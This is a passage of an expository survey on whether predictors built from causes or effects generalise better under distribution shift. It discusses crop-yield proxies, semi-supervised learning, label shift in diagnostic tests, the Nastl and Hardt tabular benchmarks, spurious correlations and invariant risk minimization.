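With rainfall alone, the best prediction is *C*₂. The error is *C*₁ + ε_Y, which has variance 2. To use the sensor as well, first correct it for rain. The sum *X* + *C*₂ equals *C*₁ + ε_X, which is fertility plus an equal amount of noise, so the best estimate of *C*₁ is half of it. The prediction becomes

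$$\hat Y = C_2 + 0.5\,(X + C_2) = 1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$$

Half of the variance of *C*₁ remains unexplained, so the squared error falls from 2 to 1.5.

The coefficient on rainfall has risen from 1 to 1.5, although an extra unit of rain still adds only one unit to the yield. The additional 0.5 offsets rain's effect on the sensor reading. If someone watered the field by one unit, the sensor reading would fall by one unit and the prediction would correctly rise by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. But anyone who read the coefficient as the effect of rain would overestimate that effect by 50%.

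The sensor reading by itself is useless here. Fertility makes *X* and *Y* move together, rain makes them move in opposite directions, and with equal variances the two influences cancel exactly. The faithfulness assumption excludes this kind of coincidence. The pattern formula would also give the sensor a zero, even though it is the only measurement with information about fertility.

### When does the proxy become harmful?

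Suppose a company fits this predictor once and then uses it in a new region, where the sensors have extra noise of variance *w*. The prediction error is

$$Y - \hat Y = 0.5\,C_1 + \varepsilon_Y - 0.5\,\varepsilon_X$$

The variance of ε_X is now 1 + *w*, so the squared error is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25(1 + *w*) = 1.5 + *w*/4. Rainfall alone still gives an error of 2, so the sensor makes the prediction worse when *w* is above 2. This happens because the model keeps its old weights. If the company had enough yields from the new region to refit the model, it would give a noisier sensor less weight, and including the sensor would never be worse than leaving it out. At *w* = 2, the weight on *X* would drop to 0.25 and the error would be 1.75.

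Other changes affect the two predictors differently:

| Change in the new region | Error with *C*₂ only | Error with *C*₂ and *X* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra variance *w* in rainfall | 2 | 1.5 |
| Extra noise *w* in the sensor | 2 | 1.5 + *w*/4 |
| Extra variance *w* in fertility | 2 + *w* | 1.5 + *w*/4 |
| Average fertility shifts by *d* | 2 + *d*² | 1.5 + *d*²/4 |

A predictor that uses only a true cause is therefore not always the safe choice. If fertility changes, the rainfall model has no input that reflects the change, and its error grows four times as fast as the error of the model with the sensor. Zuo and Wang give this as one reason predictors restricted to causes often do no better than ordinary ones in benchmark tests.

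### Choosing without seeing the outcome

The company usually has sensor readings and rainfall data for a new region before it has any yields. In this example those are enough to decide whether to use the sensor, as long as fertility has the same average and variance as in the training data. The variance of *X* minus the variance of *C*₂ is 2 + *w*, so the company should drop the sensor when this difference exceeds 4. More generally, Zuo and Wang show that the threshold is 2 divided by the fitted weight on *X*.

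Their method learns such rules from data that come from many environments, such as different days or regions:

1. Fit one predictor for each set of candidate variables, using the labelled data from all the training environments together.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations, and record how large an error each predictor makes there.
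3. Train a selector that uses the summary to choose a predictor, or a weighted average of several, with the smallest expected error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from the unlabelled inputs and apply the selector.

Users don't have to specify which variables are causes, but the method needs training environments in which the proxy sometimes failed, because otherwise it can't learn the signs of failure. With many variables, there are too many possible sets to try, so a second version learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each variable instead.

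Zuo and Wang tested the method on their small model in 60 environments that shifted the average of *C*₁ or added noise to *C*₂ or *X*. The table gives the average squared errors.

| Training data | Adaptive choice | Always drop *X* | Always keep *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts as strong as in the test | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Shifts up to half as strong | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| No shifts | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
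| Few environments and very noisy outcomes | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |

Adapting helped, but most of the improvement over the causal predictor came from including the proxy. With few environments and noisy outcomes, always keeping *X* was better than adapting. The averages depend on the mix of shifts, and a test with more broken proxies would have favoured dropping *X* more often.

A more flexible alternative lets every coefficient vary with the summary. Its error was lower, at 1.81, when the training shifts covered the test shifts. But adding eight irrelevant variables raised its error to 3.02, while the error of the adaptive choice rose only to 2.15. The flexible model has to estimate how each coefficient changes, including those that shouldn't change.

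The first real application predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, with each day as an environment. The adaptive method had a mean squared error of 33.78, about 4% below the 35.08 of ordinary least squares. The flexible model did better, at 30.37. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only variables whose relationship with the target is the same in every training environment, found no acceptable set, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. In every round of testing, the tuning procedure chose a weighted average of predictors over a single set of variables. The gain therefore came from averaging predictors and isn't direct evidence that the method detected a broken proxy.

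The second application predicted income from about 1.7 million US census records, with each state as an environment. The adaptive method gained very little here. Its error was 0.6140, compared with 0.6165 for least squares and 0.6134 for the flexible model, and these differences are much smaller than the variation between groups of states. The risk of the flexible model was clearer. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one, the flexible model's error nearly doubled to 1.1792, mostly because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The adaptive method's error was 0.6152 with the same kind of summary.

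No rule of this kind can work when two different changes have the same effect on the inputs. Suppose the variance of the sensor reading *X* is higher by 4 in a new region. The sensors may be worse, or the soil may vary more from field to field. Either change would leave the relationship between *X* and rainfall as it was, so the inputs would have exactly the same distribution. The company should drop the sensors if they are worse, because the error is 2 without them and 2.5 with them. But it should keep them if the soil varies more, because dropping them would raise the error from 2.5 to 6. A shift in the average reading is just as ambiguous, since it could come from richer soil or from bad calibration. More unlabelled readings wouldn't help. The company would have to harvest some fields, or test the sensors on soil whose fertility it already knows.

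## What changes when a model learns to infer causes from effects?

In the crop example, sensor readings from a new region could show whether to keep using the sensors before anyone harvested the fields. Inputs without outcomes can sometimes also help a model learn how the inputs relate to the target. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that this depends on whether the inputs are causes or effects of the target.

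The argument assumes independence of cause and mechanism, which means that the mechanism, P(effect | cause), carries no information about the distribution of the cause, P(cause). Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations in the two countries are at different altitudes, but the physics that makes high places colder is the same, so P(temperature | altitude) should be similar. P(altitude | temperature) is less likely to be similar, because the probable altitude of a station at 5°C depends partly on how many high stations the country has.

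"Independence" here means that knowing how altitudes are distributed doesn't help work out how altitude affects temperature, and that changing either the distribution or the effect leaves the other as it was. Altitude and temperature themselves are strongly correlated. The postulate that Blöbaum and colleagues used to compare prediction errors is a special case of this independence.

### Why unlabelled inputs help in one direction

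Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs, which are usually cheaper to collect. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(*X*), but predicting *Y* requires P(*Y* | *X*), so they can improve predictions only if P(*X*) carries information about P(*Y* | *X*).

If the input is the cause, P(*Y* | *X*) is the mechanism, and by assumption P(*X*) contains no information about it. For example, a census that lists everyone's age doesn't reveal the voting age.

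If the input is the effect, its distribution blends the mechanism's results for each value of the target:

$$P(X) = \sum_y P(X \mid y)\,P(y)$$

When *Y* causes *X*, P(*X* | *y*) and P(*y*) determine both P(*X*) and, by Bayes' rule, P(*Y* | *X*), so unlabelled inputs can contain information about P(*Y* | *X*). Suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, and the kind determines whether a coin weighs about 7.5 or 8.5 grams. Weighing every coin reveals two clusters, and one labelled coin from each is enough to sort the rest.

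Recognizing handwritten digits, where the writer's intention produces the image, is like sorting the coins. Images of 7s tend to look more like each other than like images of 1s, so unlabelled images can reveal these groups. A digit may have more than one group, such as 7s with and without a horizontal stroke (von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues, 2019, *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*).

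Unlabelled inputs don't always help in the anticausal direction. If the scales were too imprecise to separate the two kinds of coin, the weights would form a single hump, and a method looking for two clusters might split it in the wrong place. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite an earlier result that relying on clusters can make a classifier worse even when each class follows a simple bell curve.

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, calculated how quickly a model can learn from *m* labelled and *n* unlabelled examples. In the causal direction, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to *k*/*m*, where *k* is the number of values the cause can take, regardless of the number of unlabelled examples. In the anticausal direction with *k*′ classes, it shrinks in proportion to (*k*′ + 1)/(*m* + *n*), so unlabelled examples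 speed up learning as much as labelled ones.

The anticausal result requires that unlabelled inputs alone determine the distribution of each class, though not which class is which. This condition holds when each class follows a bell curve, but not when the only input is a single yes-or-no medical test. If all we know is that 13.5% of people test positive, we can't work out how common the disease is, how often the test misses it, or how often it gives a false alarm.

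The assumed direction can also change how a model uses the same data. In *Causal vs. Anticausal merging of predictors*, Garrido Mejia, Blöbaum and colleagues combined partial information about a yes-or-no target and two inputs by choosing the least specific distribution that matched the known averages. When they knew how every pair of variables was related, treating the inputs as causes led to logistic regression, and treating them as effects led to linear discriminant analysis. These two standard classifiers weighted the inputs in the same proportions here.

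The results differed when nobody had measured the second input together with the target. The causal model ignored that input. The anticausal model could use it, because it assumed that the target caused some of the correlation between the two inputs. That assumption would be wrong if the inputs were correlated for some other reason.

### Evidence from published studies

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction on results from three earlier studies. They sorted the datasets by causal direction and checked where semi-supervised methods had done better than ordinary ones.

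| Datasets | Causal | Anticausal or confounded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 classification benchmarks | No significant gain in the only one | Gains in most |
| 26 other classification datasets | No significant gain in any of 3 | Gains in several |
| 31 regression datasets | Little gain in 9 | Gains in all 7 |

"Confounded" means that an input and the target share an unobserved cause, in which case unlabelled inputs may also help.

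The classification results are weak evidence because they include only four causal datasets. The regression results are stronger, with a p-value of 0.0156 for the anticausal datasets and 0.6523 for the causal ones. But 0.0156 is the lowest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets, so it reflects the consistency of the gains, not their size. Finding a significant gain in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Schölkopf and colleagues call their sorting of the classification datasets subjective, though they sorted the regression datasets before analysing them.

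Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, collected many more results, all from language tasks. They counted summarisation as causal because the article exists before someone writes the summary. They counted inferring a reviewer's opinion from a review as anticausal because the opinion led to the review. They also looked at domain adaptation, which here meant training a model on one kind of text and then adjusting it with a small labelled sample of another. They expected this to work better in the causal direction, where the mechanism should stay the same.

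| Method | Average gain, causal tasks | Average gain, anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 (55 results) | 1.70 (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 (22 results) | 1.26 (11 results) | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the individual results vary widely. On causal tasks, the gains from semi-supervised learning had a standard deviation of 4.23, about a hundred times their average. Many of the causal tasks also involve writing text or marking up a sentence, while typical anticausal tasks involve choosing a category, and this could explain some of the gap. Jin and colleagues warn that selection bias and unequal research effort may also have affected the results.

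The domain-adaptation result is hard to interpret because a stable mechanism would be compatible with either a large or a small gain. If the mechanism stays the same, the original model might need little adjustment, so the gain would be small. But Schölkopf and colleagues explain that adjustment can still help, because a model trained on limited data may fit well only where those data were common. For example, the best straight line for *Y* = *X*² has a slope of 1 when *X* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 when *X* is spread evenly between 1 and 2.

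Jin and colleagues also controlled the causal direction in an experiment. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and added noise to either the English or the encrypted text. The noisy version counted as the effect. Training on unlabelled text raised the score for predicting the effect by 2 to 4 points and the score for predicting the cause by 38. However, that training consisted of removing noise from corrupted sentences, which is also part of recovering a clean cause from a noisy effect. This overlap may account for much of the difference.

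A more direct test of the independence assumption measured how many bits it took to describe pairs of original and translated sentences. If cause and mechanism share no information, describing the original first and then the translation should take fewer bits than the reverse. This was true in five of six datasets. But in both English–French datasets, describing the English first took fewer bits, whichever language was the original. For that pair, the result seems to depend more on the language than on the causal direction.

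### What stays fixed when conditions change?

Under the independence assumption, a change in the distribution of a cause gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism that produces its effect. A model that predicts an effect *Y* from its cause *X* can therefore keep its estimate of P(*Y* | *X*) when P(*X*) changes, which is called covariate shift. In the anticausal direction, the model predicts a cause *Y* from its effect *X*. If *Y* becomes more or less common, P(*X* | *Y*) stays the same but P(*Y* | *X*) changes. This is called label shift, or prior probability shift.

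A diagnostic test shows how large the change can be. Suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of people without it (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 people.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 900 | 90 |
| False positives | 450 | 495 |
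| Chance that a positive result means disease | 67% | 15% |

The test works the same way in both populations. A positive result is 18 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by 18. But the odds before testing are 1 to 9 in one population and 1 to 99 in the other.

A model trained where 10% of people have the disease would still give a probability of 67% where only 1% do. Correcting it doesn't require any new diagnoses. If *q* is the share of people who test positive and π is the share who have the disease, then

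$$q = 0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{q - 0.05}{0.85}$$

In the second population, 5.85% of people test positive, so π is 1%. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a more general version of this correction. Their version requires that different values of π produce different distributions of test results. A test that was positive equally often in people with and without the disease would not meet this requirement.

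The correction also fails if the test itself has changed. If the false positive rate had risen from 5% to 10%, the formula would put the prevalence at 6.8% instead of 1%.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, used this reasoning to study two ways of judging a medical prediction model. Discrimination measures how well the model separates people with a disease from people without it. Sensitivity and specificity are examples, as is the AUC, the probability that a random person with the disease gets a higher score than a random person without it (ties count as half). Calibration measures whether the predicted risks are correct, so that about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease.

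Discrimination depends on P(*X* | *Y*), while calibration depends on P(*Y* | *X*). When a model infers a cause *Y* from its effects *X*, as is typical in diagnosis, a different mix of patients therefore disrupts calibration but leaves discrimination unchanged.

When a model predicts an effect from its causes, as in many forecasts of future illness, a change in how common the causes are leaves calibration the same but usually changes discrimination. Suppose 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers develop a disease, and a model predicts these risks. The predictions are correct both in a clinic where 30% of patients smoke and in one where 70% do. But treating smokers as the high-risk group identifies 63% of future cases in the first clinic and 90% in the second, while specificity falls from 73% to 34% and the AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.62.

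These results require that only the distribution of the cause differs between the two groups of patients. Calibration is guaranteed to carry over to the new group only if the model predicted the correct risk for every kind of patient in the original group and the new group contains no other kinds. If the inputs and the outcome share a cause, as yellow fingers and lung cancer do, a change in that cause can affect both discrimination and calibration.

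Van Amsterdam used data from a published review of models for heart disease to test the prediction about discrimination. The review recorded each model's AUC in the original study and in later studies of other patients. The variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times as large for forecasting models as for diagnostic models, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 15.1. But only 16 of the 1,170 later studies tested diagnostic models, and those 16 covered 11 models. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so van Amsterdam could not test the prediction about calibration.

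Van Amsterdam acknowledges that sorting models into diagnosis and forecasting is also only a rough guide to causal direction, because many diagnostic models include risk factors such as age. Other reviews have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common a disease is. One possible reason is that hospitals see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. If so, P(*X* | *Y*) changes too, and discrimination is no longer stable.

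Van Amsterdam argues that when a model is used in a new hospital, a change in only one of the two measures is more reassuring than no change in either, because two stable measures suggest that the patients were too similar to provide a real test of the model's robustness.

### When cause and mechanism are not independent

The independence assumption can fail. Lopez-Paz's *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the example of precious stones, whose price depends on their rarity, so a list of stones without prices would still provide some information about the prices. Jin and colleagues mention a classroom, where someone may tailor a question to the person answering if they know that person. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that a hidden common cause of the inputs and the target can create a link between P(*X*) and P(*Y* | *X*).

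Even if cause and mechanism are independent, unlabelled inputs can reduce a model's average error when it predicts effects from causes. They show which inputs are common, but not the correct prediction for any particular input. Someone who has to approximate *Y* = *X*² with a straight line, for example, can use them to choose a line that fits well where most inputs lie. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this distinction to explain why some proofs show that semi-supervised learning helps regardless of causal direction.

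### Models with both causes and effects

Medical records usually contain both risk factors and symptoms. Let *X*<sub>C</sub> stand for the inputs that are causes and *X*<sub>E</sub> for those that are effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues start from a general form of the lung-cancer formula:

$$P(Y \mid X_C, X_E) \;\propto\; P(Y \mid X_C)\,P(X_E \mid Y, X_C)$$

The distribution of the causes, P(*X*<sub>C</sub>), doesn't appear in it, so learning more about that distribution doesn't help. But unlabelled records also show how the effects vary among people with the same causes:

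$$P(X_E \mid X_C) = \sum_y P(y \mid X_C)\,P(X_E \mid y, X_C)$$

This combines the same two factors that determine the prediction, so a semi-supervised method should look for clusters in the effects after taking the causes into account.

Suppose a substance in the blood rises with age in healthy people and falls with age in people with a disease. An ordinary clustering method might separate the young from the old. A method that modelled how the level changes with age would find two lines, and a few labelled patients would show which line belonged to the disease. In a similar example, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that ordinary methods could misclassify almost half the cases.

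Their results on real patients were mixed. They used 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients at a time, and compared several methods with logistic regression trained only on the labelled patients. One of their methods raised accuracy from 63% to 66% on diabetes data and from 53% to 72% on heart-disease data. But a standard semi-supervised method reached 75% on heart disease, and a model with the same causal structure reached 67% on diabetes without using unlabelled patients. Another of their methods did best on diabetes, at 70%, but got only 52% on heart disease.

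*Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) uses a similar approach for populations in which the causes have a different distribution. The model describes the target and its effects given the causes, but not the distribution of the causes, which can therefore change without making the model wrong.

These methods require someone to decide which inputs are causes and which are effects. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) notes that this isn't always known, but that it may not be too difficult to tell in medicine.

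The direction is often less clear in language tasks, where it can depend on how researchers collected the data. Jin and colleagues compare two question-answering datasets. For SQuAD, people chose a piece of text and then wrote questions about it, so answering the questions is anticausal. For Natural Questions, people added answers to existing search queries, so the same task is causal. Similarly, inferring a writer's intention is anticausal if the writer stated it before writing, but causal if someone else judged it from the text. Jin and colleagues recommend that researchers record the direction when they collect data.

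Even digit recognition can be either causal or anticausal. When a clerk types in postcodes from handwritten envelopes, the writer's intention causes the image, and the image causes the clerk's label. Predicting what the writer meant from the image is therefore anticausal, while predicting what the clerk typed is causal, although the two labels differ only when the clerk makes a mistake. Unlabelled images should help in both cases, because the clerk learned to read from similar handwriting, so the mechanism that produces the labels is not independent of the images.

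## Do predictors built only from causes hold up better in new conditions?

In the crop example, the model that used only rainfall kept the same error when the sensors got worse, but its error grew quickly when the soil changed. Whether causes alone give a safer prediction depends on what changes and by how much. The main theoretical argument for using only causes is about the worst case.

### The worst-case argument

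Take the chain *C → Y → E* again, where *Y = C + N*₁ and *E = Y + N*₂. The best prediction from both variables was 0.2*C* + 0.8*E*, with a mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 1.00 for the cause alone. Suppose that in a new environment, such as another hospital or another year, something outside the system fixes *C* at a value *c* and *E* at a value *e*. The target is then *c + N*₁, and a predictor *aC + bE* has an expected squared error of

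$$\big((1-a)\,c - b\,e\big)^2 + 1$$

If *b* isn't zero, a large enough *e* makes this error as large as we like. If *b* is zero but *a* isn't 1, a large enough *c* does the same. Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the weights of the causal predictor, keep the error at 1 for all values of *c* and *e*.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general version of this result:

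$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here θ stands for the predictor's coefficients, ℓ for its error, and *Q* for any distribution that interventions on the inputs could produce. The formula picks the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error, and these are the causal ones.

The table compares the two predictors after several changes, when nobody refits them.

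| Change in the new environment | Error with *C* only | Error with *C* and *E* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average of *C* shifts by any amount | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Average of *E* shifts by *d*, but *Y* doesn't change | 1.00 | 0.20 + 0.64*d*² |
| *E* has the same mean and variance but no longer depends on *Y* | 1.00 | 3.08 |
| Average of *N*₁ shifts by *m* | 1.00 + *m*² | 0.20 + 0.04*m*² |

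When the effect stops depending on the target, the model with both variables does worse than always guessing zero, which would have an error of 2. But it still beats the causal predictor when the changes are small. The causal predictor does better only when the shift *d* exceeds about 1.1, or three quarters of the effect's standard deviation. If the effect gets noisier instead, the causal predictor does better only when the added noise has more than five times the variance of the original noise. In similar simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal features were the best choice only under a strong shift.

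The guarantee also depends on several assumptions, one of which is that the inputs include every direct cause of the target. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) proves that a predictor with only some of the causes can have the same relationship with the target in every training environment and still fail in a new one, because the missing causes may change there.

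Second, the new environment must not change the target's own mechanism, including its noise. When the average of *N*₁ shifts, as in the last row of the table, the causal predictor's error grows 25 times as fast as the error of the model that uses the effect.

Third, the model has to have learned the mechanism correctly, including for inputs outside the range of the training data. A straight line fitted to *Y* = *X*², for example, doesn't meet this condition.

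Finally, a predictor built only from causes is the better choice only if its users care about the worst case. A hospital that expects only modest changes may reasonably prefer the predictor with the lower typical error.

### Sixteen tests on tabular data

Nastl and Hardt tested whether predictors built only from causes do in practice hold up better in new conditions. They used 16 classification tasks with data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several environments, so they could train a model in some and test it in others.

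They sorted each task's features with help from published research and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affected the target and the target was unlikely to affect it. The broader "arguably causal" group also included features that plausibly affected the target and features where influence might run both ways. They called a feature anticausal if the target almost certainly affected it and the reverse was hard to argue.

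In one task, the model had to predict whether a person had a diagnosis of diabetes, and the environments were racial groups. The dataset had 25 features:

- The 4 causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.
- The 17 arguably causal features included those 4, along with obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise and mental health. Diet affects the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to change their diet.
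- The 6 anticausal features included high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease. Health insurance was also in this group, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get it.

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, and tuned them on data from the training environments. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and another 468,000 to check that those results were robust.

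In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, within the margin of error. The models with the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those with only the causal features in all 16. In 7 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

The causal features also did no better at limiting the drop in accuracy under new conditions, which can be small even for a model that is less accurate overall. Accuracy dropped significantly more with the causal features than with all features in 7 tasks. It dropped less in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model again just predicted the most common answer.

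These results are strong evidence against picking a few well-established causes and discarding everything else. They are weaker evidence about a predictor that has all the causes. For two tasks about intensive-care patients, the causal group had only 5 of 7,491 features, so it almost certainly left out important causes. The arguably causal group comes closer to having all the causes, and its drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of all features in 15 of the 16 tasks. In some tasks the two groups were nearly the same, such as sepsis, where 39 of the 40 features were arguably causal.

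Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Subsets did significantly better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Every subset that did better left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't support causal predictors.

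### What the anticausal features added

Five of the tasks had anticausal features. Models that used only these features did no better than a constant guess in the training environments on any of the five tasks, and they did extremely badly in the new environments on two. But adding the anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments on all five.

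This shows that effects don't always predict better than causes. The effects in these datasets seem to have been too noisy. High blood pressure, for example, is also common among people without diabetes. The causes weren't much better, though, and often didn't beat a constant guess either.

Features with no value by themselves can help in combination. One reason is that accuracy counts only the final yes or no. Suppose 13% of people have diabetes, and people with diabetes are three times as likely as others to have some symptom. The symptom raises a person's probability of diabetes to 31%, so the best guess is still "no". Suppose also that known causes put some people's risk at 30%. The best guess for them is "no" too, but if one of them has the symptom, the probability rises to 56% and the best guess becomes "yes". Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also hold for balanced accuracy,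 which gives both answers equal weight, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The poor results in new environments have another possible explanation. If a disease is more common in a new place because its causes are more common there, a model that uses only symptoms will still base its predictions on the old frequency. A model that also uses the causes can adjust for the difference. In the table for the chain, the combined predictor's error stays at exactly 0.20 when the average of *C* shifts.

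### Did the causal features have a stable relationship with the target?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these tests didn't meet the theory's conditions. They looked at the three datasets with the largest gaps between predictors using causal features and predictors using all features. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between environments. For predicting income, these included place of birth and race. Many features without a causal label had a relationship with the target that changed little or not at all, so it is unsurprising that they helped.

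Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables influenced both the features and the target. A feature correctly labeled as a cause can also have an unstable relationship with the target if the strength of its effect depends on local conditions. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

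Machlanski and colleagues also generated data in which a causal predictor wins. The target was

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a set of other features and *s* is 1 in the training data. With *s* still at 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. With *s* at −1, so that the other features had the opposite relationship with the target, the model with only *x* did better.

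Suppose *x* and **r** are uncorrelated, the noise has variance 1, and the **r** term contributes variance *v* in training. If the new environment multiplies that term by *s*, the error is 1 + *s*²*v* without the other features, **r**, and 1 + (1 − *s*)²*v* with them. Dropping them is better only when *s* is below one half, meaning their relationship with the target has lost more than half its strength or reversed.

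This simulation supports causal features less than it first appears to. The equation generates *y* from **r**, so if read as a structural equation, it makes **r** a cause of *y* whose influence changes. The result shows that a model should drop inputs with an unstable relationship to the target, whether or not they are causes.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks Nastl and Hardt disproved the theory, which they don't claim to have done. They attribute their results to assumptions that these datasets probably don't satisfy. But the reply doesn't help someone who has to choose features for a new environment. Experts chose the causal features carefully, and the relationships still changed. Checking for stability requires data from several environments, and even then a relationship can change in the next one.

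Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, focus on unobserved common causes. Suppose a higher dose of a drug helps patients equally in every hospital, but hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses, and nobody recorded how sick the patients were. Higher doses may then go with worse recovery in the combined data, and the relationship between dose and recovery depends on which hospitals are included. Reddy and colleagues show that in such cases a good predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment, and that proxies for the missing cause can help.

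In slides on the same work, Reddy and colleagues compare the three groups of features from Nastl and Hardt. A method that combines many decision trees had an accuracy in new environments of 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal features and 77.0% with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all features (73.3%). Most of the improvement came from including more of the likely causes, and the remaining features added little.

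### Do the tests contain harmful changes?

A spurious correlation helps a model in its training environments but may fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the diagnosis and predicts it well. But a model that relies on the tube would miss undiagnosed patients, who need a diagnosis most.

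In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most standard tests don't include changes of this kind. In most of the leading datasets they examined, models that were more accurate in the training environments also tended to be more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. They derive the conditions under which a change exposes a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Models trained in the ordinary way may therefore do well in these tests because the shortcuts they learned still work.

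This explains why causal predictors might not score better on a benchmark. It also means that the case for using them depends on how often harmful changes happen in practice. Models that ignore the affected correlations will score better on a test that includes only harmful changes, but a benchmark can't show how common those changes are.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that failures from spurious correlations happen within existing benchmarks. The researchers searched for groups of test examples on which models with higher accuracy in training environments had lower accuracy. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and found the examples that the apparently best models got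 wrong. Some of the groups contained more than half of the test set.

A search like this will tend to find examples with the pattern it looks for. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples in each group were meaningfully similar, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But finding these groups doesn't show that a causal predictor would do better on them, or that any improvement would make up for lower accuracy on the remaining examples.

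### Invariant risk minimization

For images and text, nobody can simply list the causal features, because the inputs are pixels or words. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such cases. The model learns a representation Φ, a set of features that it computes from the input, along with a classifier *w* that uses those features to predict the target. Ordinary training minimises the total error over all the training data. IRM also requires the same classifier to be the best one in every training environment:

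$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the error in environment *e*. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the chain, the best weight on the effect was 0.8 in an environment with a variance σ² of 4, and about 0.95 in one with a variance of 20. A model that used the effect would therefore need different weights in the two environments, while a model with only the cause would use a weight of 1 in both and so satisfies the constraint.

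The exact problem is too hard to solve for large models, so researchers usually add a penalty to ordinary training:

$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

In this version Φ produces the prediction directly, and *w* is a number that multiplies it. If making *w* slightly larger or smaller than 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the predictor isn't the best one for that environment and the penalty is positive. λ sets the penalty's weight.

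IRM has often done worse than ordinary training on standard benchmarks. For PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists an average accuracy of 81.1% for IRM and 83.8% for ordinary training. IRM never beat an ordinary model using the arguably causal features on the 8 tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test it.

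IRM does better than ordinary training when a shortcut's correlation with the label reverses. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three text-classification tasks. It classed judging whether a book review was helpful and finding the topic of a news article as causal tasks, because the text influences the answer. It classed telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions as anticausal, because the genre influences the description.

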